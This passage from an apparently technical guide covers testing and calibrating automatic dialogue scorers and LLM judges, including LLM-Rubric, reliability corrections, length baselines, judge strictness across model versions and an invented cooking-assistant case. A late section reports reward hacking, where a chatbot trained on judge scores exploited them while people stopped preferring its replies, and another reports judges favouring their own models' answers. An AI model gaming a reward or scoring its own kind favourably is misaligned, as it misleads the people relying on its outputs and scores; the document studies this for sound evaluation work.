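| Efficiency | 0.20 | 0.433 to 0.696 | 0.053 |
| Correctness | 0.30 | 0.708 to 0.866 | 0.047 |
| Relevance | 0.20 | 0.581 to 0.788 | 0.041 |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | 0.569 to 0.908 | 0.034 |
| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.836 to 0.924 | 0.018 |

Efficiency affects the ranking more than correctness does, despite its smaller weight, and it is a poor predictor of whether agents do what users ask. The Spearman correlation with the share of requests met, calculated from the published averages, is 0.15 for efficiency and 0.60 for correctness. Efficiency may still be worth rewarding, since tool calls take time and cost money, but it shouldn't determine which assistant ranks as the most helpful.

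The weighting decided first place. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.817 overall and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.809, although Opus met far more requests. GPT-5.4-mini's higher efficiency was worth 0.018 points, more than its 0.008-point lead. With equal weights for all five aspects, Opus would come first, 0.813 to 0.811. Gholami and colleagues caution against reading anything into differences this small.

In 1997, PARADISE dealt with uneven spread by putting every measure on a common scale before applying the weights. Doing the same here would make the stated weights better reflect each aspect's influence, but GPT-5.4-mini would still come first. The weights still depend on a judgement about what the assistant is for, so developers should check whether their ranking holds under other reasonable weights and publish the separate scores next to the total.

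## Calibrating and testing an automatic scorer

Weights set by hand don't reflect how well each predictor works. A team with some rated conversations can instead calibrate the scorer by training a small model to predict people's ratings from the raw scores. A calibrated scorer still needs testing on new data before anyone relies on it, and the same tests work for small predictors and LLM judges.

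### Nine questions and a small network

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, calibrated a judge of IT-help conversations about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-3.5, reads the conversation and answers nine multiple-choice questions, with a separate call for each. Eight are about dimensions such as naturalness, citations and conciseness. The ninth is about overall satisfaction, from 1 to 4.
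2. The program records the probability that the model gives to every possible answer, not just the answer it would choose.
3. A small neural network takes the probabilities for all nine questions and predicts how one particular person would answer one of them.
4. The final score is the average of the possible answers, weighted by the network's probabilities.

For question i and rater a, the network calculates

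z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

p = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)[1; z₂]).

Here x is the list of probabilities from the language model, and σ is a function that lets the network learn nonlinear relationships. W₁, W₂ and Vᵢ are weights that all raters share, while W₁ᵃ, W₂ᵃ and Vᵢᵃ are adjustments for rater a. The 1 in each bracket adds a constant, and the softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

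The same conversation can therefore get different scores for different raters. In an invented example, the network might give a lenient rater probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30 for the four satisfaction ratings, which produces a score of 3.05. For a strict rater, it might give 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which produces a score of 2.3.

The network first learns to predict people's answers to all nine questions, which gives it nine times as many examples. Training then focuses on satisfaction.

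For the training data, Hashemi and colleagues had language models write both sides of 250 conversations, using five set-ups on each of 50 topics. Three annotators from a pool of 24 professionals rated each conversation. Excluding nine cases where a rater said the text wasn't a conversation between a user and an assistant left 741 ratings. For the final test, 13 of the 24 annotators held 223 real conversations with three of the systems and rated their own conversations.

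### What calibration gained

The table gives the results for overall satisfaction. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

| Predictor | Error, synthetic | Pearson, synthetic | Error, real | Pearson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average | 0.82 | | 0.82 | |
| Raw judge, overall question | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
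| Calibrated, overall question only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric, all nine questions | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| LLM-Rubric with the rater's own answers to the other eight | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The uncalibrated judge did worse than always guessing the average. Calibrating only its answer to the overall question barely helped. When calibration used its answers to all nine questions, the published error fell below 0.5, less than half the uncalibrated judge's error.

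However, the published errors and correlations are inconsistent. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.82 and the predictions correlate with them at r, the error can't be lower than 0.82 × √(1 − r²). For a correlation of 0.40, that minimum is 0.75, but the published error is 0.40. Hashemi and colleagues conclude from the errors that LLM-Rubric explains about three quarters of the variance in satisfaction, but a correlation of 0.40 allows at most 16%.

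The correlations are the safer guide because they imply a smaller gain. With a correlation of 0.35, LLM-Rubric would pick the higher-rated conversation from a random pair about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the calibrated overall question. Both sets of figures could be right if the correlations were calculated within each rater and then averaged, and if most of the variation came from how generously people rate. But the network that used only the overall question also had weights for each rater, so it could have learned who was generous, and its error stayed near 0.80.

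The next table gives Pearson correlations on the real conversations. The last column shows how well the network predicted satisfaction with one question removed. With the full set of questions, the correlation was 0.35.

| Question | Raw judge | LLM-Rubric | Satisfaction without this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant sound like an intelligent human? | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Could the references answer the user's questions? | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
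| Do the claims have citations? | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Do the citations support the claims? | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Did the assistant cite the best sources available? | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Is it free of redundancy? | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Is it concise? | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Is the number of turns appropriate? | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| How satisfied would you be overall? | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

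Calibration improved every submetric, though the figures for the number of turns mean little because 1 stands for too many turns, 2 for too few and 3 for about right. Removing the weights for individual raters lowered the correlation with satisfaction from 0.35 to 0.20, and skipping the first phase of training lowered it to 0.23.

Without the question about citations, the network had the overall question and seven others, and its correlation was only 0.08. It reached 0.21 with the overall question alone. Extra inputs shouldn't lower the correlation that much, so the network may be overfitting its 741 training ratings.

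The last row of the first table shows that a person's answers to the eight specific questions predict that person's satisfaction well. Better answers from the language model, GPT-3.5, would therefore probably improve its predictions of satisfaction, and current models are far stronger. Part of the 0.72 may come from a halo effect, though, because the same person gave all nine answers.

Calibration takes a modest amount of human work. The scorer performed reasonably well with a fifth of the training ratings, about six per rater, and its performance levelled off by around 30 per rater. To score a text that nobody has rated, Hashemi and colleagues suggest predicting the scores that a fixed group of trusted raters would give it and averaging them.

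### Correcting for noise in the ratings

A predictor's correlation with an average of several ratings can be at most the square root of that average's reliability. A team can calculate the reliability from the correlation between pairs of raters, using the same formula needed for Müller and colleagues' ratings of film conversations. Dividing the predictor's correlation by this maximum estimates what the correlation would be with noise-free ratings.

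USL-H is a convenient example because Phy and colleagues published the correlations between their four volunteers' ratings. They don't say they averaged the four ratings, but one of their examples suggests it. A response that keeps repeating "I'm afraid" has a human score of 0.08. With the three dimensions weighted equally, it would get that score if one of the four volunteers found it understandable and none found it sensible (0.25/3).

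| Dimension | Between two people | Ceiling | One more person | Predictor | Predictor, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Sensibleness | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Specificity | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

For understandability, the reliability is 4 × 0.45/(1 + 3 × 0.45) = 0.77, and its square root is 0.88, so noise in the ratings explains very little of that predictor's poor result.

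The column for one more person shows how well a fifth volunteer's ratings would correlate with the average of the other four. This correlation is the square root of the product of the pairwise correlation and the reliability. It is a fairer target than the ceiling, which can be much higher. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, a 2026 study of spoken English tests, the ceiling for fluency was 0.99 because 80 people had rated each recording, but a single trained rater reached only about 0.6.

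When different people rate different items, a team can split each item's raters into two random halves and correlate the halves' averages. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses this method for ratings of street images and finds a ceiling of 0.74, so correction raised a model's correlation from 0.26 to only 0.36.

The correction removes random noise but can't show whether the raters were the right people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. Both groups' averages were reliable, so the correction would not have revealed a problem with either. Researchers who publish a correlation should therefore always state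 who the raters were.

### Whether each submetric tracks its own dimension

Correlating every submetric with every human rating, as Mehri and Eskenazi did for USR, shows whether each one tracks its own dimension best. It is also worth checking what remains after removing people's general impression. If x is the submetric, y is the human rating on its dimension and z is the human rating of overall quality, the partial correlation is

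(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose predicted sensibleness correlates at 0.50 with human ratings of sensibleness and also at 0.50 with human ratings of overall quality, and the two human ratings correlate at 0.80. The partial correlation between predicted and human sensibleness, controlling for overall quality, is 0.10/0.52, or 0.19. The submetric's 0.50 correlation with human sensibleness would look respectable on its own, but the submetric mostly measures overall quality.

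This check matters more for LLM-Rubric than for most scorers, because its network predicts each dimension from the answers to all nine questions. The network could get better at predicting conciseness by learning which conversations people liked. Hashemi and colleagues didn't test how distinct their dimensions are. They cite earlier research that found one person's ratings of coherence and relevance can agree as closely as different people's ratings of the same dimension. If the human ratings overlap that much, no predictor trained on them will separate the dimensions.

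The number of systems also matters. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) correlates six dimensions using 28 averages from seven models on four datasets. It treats the results as only indicative because the same models recur across the datasets. Ratings of individual responses would give a team many more data points.

A scorer can be tested without new ratings by making small edits to the replies it scores. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a valid judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and should change when a minimal edit does. For example, in answer to a question about time, "Roughly ten minutes" should score the same for sensibleness as "About ten minutes", and "About ten kilometres" should score much lower. A judge that gives every reply a 3 meets the first condition but not the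 second.

Even a single judge can be more stable on some dimensions than on others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models answer six yes-or-no questions about responses in English and five translations. For requests such as financial advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 was very consistent across languages on whether a response explained itself (alpha was 0.97), but less so on whether it was safe (0.58). Command-A gave the same verdict on refusal 99.9% of the time, but alpha was 0.00, because hardly any responses were refusals.

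The prompt and scale also affect consistency. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that more detailed prompts made scores for Topical-Chat responses more stable. A five-point scale worked slightly better than a three-point scale, and a seven-point scale gave no consistent further improvement. These tests measure whether a judge agrees with itself, so they can give grounds to reject a scorer but can't show that its scores are correct.

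### New systems and new users

A random split of the ratings puts the same systems and users in both the training and test data. A predictor can then do well by recognising a system's style or a user's tendency to give high ratings. A better test holds out every conversation from some systems and every rating from some users.

LLM-Rubric's test on real conversations was only partly new, because all 13 users had also rated training conversations and all three systems had produced some of them. One of the three had no documents to cite, so the network could identify it from the missing answers to the four questions about citations. In training, this system averaged 2.3 for satisfaction, while the other set-ups averaged 2.9 to 3.1. In the real conversations, its average was nearly the same as that of one of the other two systems (2.67 against 2.70). If the network had learned to predict low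 satisfaction for this system, that could have hurt its predictions as well as helped them.

A judge can also work on one task and fail on another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and a language model scored work that participants had produced with AI systems. The model's scores correlated with the people's average at 0.58 for image generation, but at only 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. A team that tested the judge only on image generation would have overestimated it on the other two tasks. Similarly, the DSTC12 contestants' development results didn't carry over to new conversations.

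Calibration and testing need separate data. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes using one set of rated texts to fit the adjustment and another only to measure agreement. Choosing a prompt, a threshold or a set of weights also counts as fitting, so it should not use the test set.

The number of users can matter more than the number of conversations. Suppose ten users each rate 20 conversations, and two ratings by the same user correlate at 0.2 because some people are stricter than others. For estimating an average, the 200 ratings are only as informative as 200/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 42, independent ones. One rating from each of 200 users would give a much more precise estimate.

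### Length and the overall score as baselines

A submetric should outperform a simple baseline such as response length, which is easy to measure and may predict preferences because people often prefer detailed answers. Chen and colleagues found that a baseline using only the surface form of the texts reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. On one of them, MT-Bench, where people choose the better of two responses, it matched 67.4% of the votes. An automatic judge that agrees with people two thirds of the time on such data may therefore be responding only to length and formatting.

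The partial correlation formula also works here, with length as z. Suppose a specificity score correlates at 0.42 with people's ratings and at 0.80 with length, and the ratings correlate at 0.45 with length. The partial correlation is only 0.11, so the team could replace the scorer with a word count and lose little.

The other baseline is a single overall score from the same judge. If it predicts people's ratings of sensibleness as well as the sensibleness score does, the separate score adds expense without improving the prediction. Hashemi and colleagues made the right comparison for overall satisfaction, and their nine questions beat the calibrated overall question by 0.35 to 0.21. But nine calls cost more than one, so a single call to a stronger model would also be a fair baseline. They also tested FActScore, which checks facts and did about as well as the overall question (0.22), but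 they didn't test length.

### Severity and version changes

Correlation doesn't show how strict a judge is. If a judge takes a point off every score, its correlation with human scores stays the same. This doesn't matter for ranking responses, but it does matter if a team requires an average score of at least 4 before releasing a chatbot.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which found that separate calls roughly halve halo, also measured how strictly models score essays. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but on average Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points.

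New versions of a model also changed the scores:

| Change of model | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a team upgraded its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 without checking, its scores would drop sharply even though dialogue quality had not. Teams can't always keep using the old version, since the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

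Calibration corrects much of the difference in strictness. Without it, the average error across the judges was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average difference from the human scores, measured on 100 essays, reduced the error to 160, and measuring it on only ten reduced the error to 167. The remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays, which subtracting a constant can't correct. Averaging repeated calls makes a score steadier but doesn't bring it much closer to the human one.

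The error left after calibration is serious when a threshold decides the outcome. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap judges initially wrongly failed 56% of all essays, measured against the human scores. Calibration cut that to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%, so it still got about a quarter of the essays wrong.

The same limit applies to more elaborate rescaling. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that rescaling a judge's scores didn't help as much as including human-rated examples in its prompt. Even with the examples, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.18.

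To detect a version change, Sunkavalli recommends scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions and comparing the averages. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes above, but the 19-point change needed about 100. If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of about 50 points across essays, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 50/√20, or 11 points. A 19-point change could easily be mistaken for noise at that sample size, while a 133-point change would be clear.

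These results come from one author's study of essays on one hosting platform, and the sizes of the shifts won't carry over to dialogue. The method will carry over, and a team can keep a fixed set of rated conversations to apply it to.

Strictness can also depend on which model wrote the response. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score all the answers on six dimensions. Three trained people also rated each answer. The researchers then fitted a regression of roughly this form:

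judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the judge wrote the answer) + d (if a related model wrote it).

The human score accounts for real differences in quality, so c and d measure favouritism. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores. Subtracting one constant from all of a judge's scores can't correct this, because the bias differs between the systems being compared. A team that compares chatbots from several companies should fit this regression or use judges from more than one model family.

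### When a submetric becomes a reward

All these tests assume that nobody has trained the chatbot to raise the score. Gandhi and colleagues trained for two submetrics, similarity to the real reply and completeness. The scores rose, but people stopped preferring the replies.

Gandhi and colleagues measured how far the model drifted with a metric that was not part of the reward, the average log-probability the model assigned to replies people had actually given. It started at −3.56. After training on the judge's scores, it fell to −4.4 for a model that replied directly and to −10.2 for one that reasoned first. The reasoning model also got the higher score from the judge, about 1.8 out of 2 compared with 1.4, so ranking the two models by the judge's scores put them in the wrong order.

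Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of the simpler exploits, but new ones appeared. Training directly on people's real replies worked much better. It raised the log-probability to −1.72, and people then preferred the model's reply to the real one 47% of the time, up from 36.5% before training.

A team that trains on submetrics should therefore keep at least one check out of the reward, preferably regular comparisons by people, and stop training when the reward and that check diverge. Using a judge's score to choose the best of 50 prompts or 100 candidate replies tends to exploit the same weaknesses, but less than training does. After any of these, the team should test the scorer again on the system's new output, because its earlier correlation was measured on replies that had not been selected for high scores.

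### A decision about sensibleness

Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant and wants an LLM judge to score the sensibleness of its replies. The company would use the scores to pick out bad replies for staff to read, and also to block bad replies before users see them. All the figures in this example are invented.

The team collects 600 replies, each from a different user, from three versions of the assistant that the team didn't use when writing the prompt. Three people rate every reply as sensible or not, and the majority decides. They also rate how true and how interesting each reply is. The raters' pairwise correlation is 0.55, so the average of three has a reliability of 0.79, and a fourth person's ratings would correlate with that average at about 0.66.

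*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends using trusted labels to measure how often a judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects a response. A reliability coefficient can't replace these rates, because it depends partly on which responses the judge scored. The team includes both rates and sets all its limits before looking at the results.

| Test | Requirement | Result | Passed |
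|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's average | At least 0.66 | 0.68 | yes |
| Highest correlation with another dimension | At least 0.10 lower | 0.41, for interest | yes |
| Correlation of length with people's average | At least 0.10 lower | 0.15 | yes |
| Correlation of the judge's overall score with people's average | At least 0.10 lower | 0.52 | yes |
| Lowest correlation in any of the three versions | At least 0.55 | 0.60 | yes |
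| Sensible replies flagged | At most 10% | 30 of 540, or 5.6% | yes |
| Senseless replies missed | At most 10% | 12 of 60, or 20% | no |

The judge clearly fails the last test. With 60 senseless replies, the true share it misses could be anywhere from about 12% to 32%, which is entirely above the limit.

The team therefore decides not to use the judge to block replies, but accepts it for choosing which replies staff should read. Of the 78 replies it flagged, 48 (62%) were senseless, compared with 10% of replies picked at random. In 10,000 replies with the same mix, it would flag 1,300, including 800 of the 1,000 senseless ones.

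A lower threshold would catch more of them. But if the team uses these 600 replies to pick a new threshold, it will need fresh replies to test it.

The two error rates also let the team estimate how often the assistant fails. The judge flagged 13% of the replies, although only 10% were senseless. The corrected estimate is

(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate),

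which is (0.13 − 0.056)/(0.80 − 0.056), or 10%. If the judge flags 16% of the next version's replies, the estimate rises to 14%. This assumes that the error rates stay the same, so staff should also read some replies that the judge didn't flag.

The approval covers one model, one prompt and one kind of conversation. Before changing the judge's model or prompt, the team scores 100 of the rated replies with both versions and compares the results. If the company trains the assistant on the judge's scores, it has to repeat the whole test with new replies and ratings.
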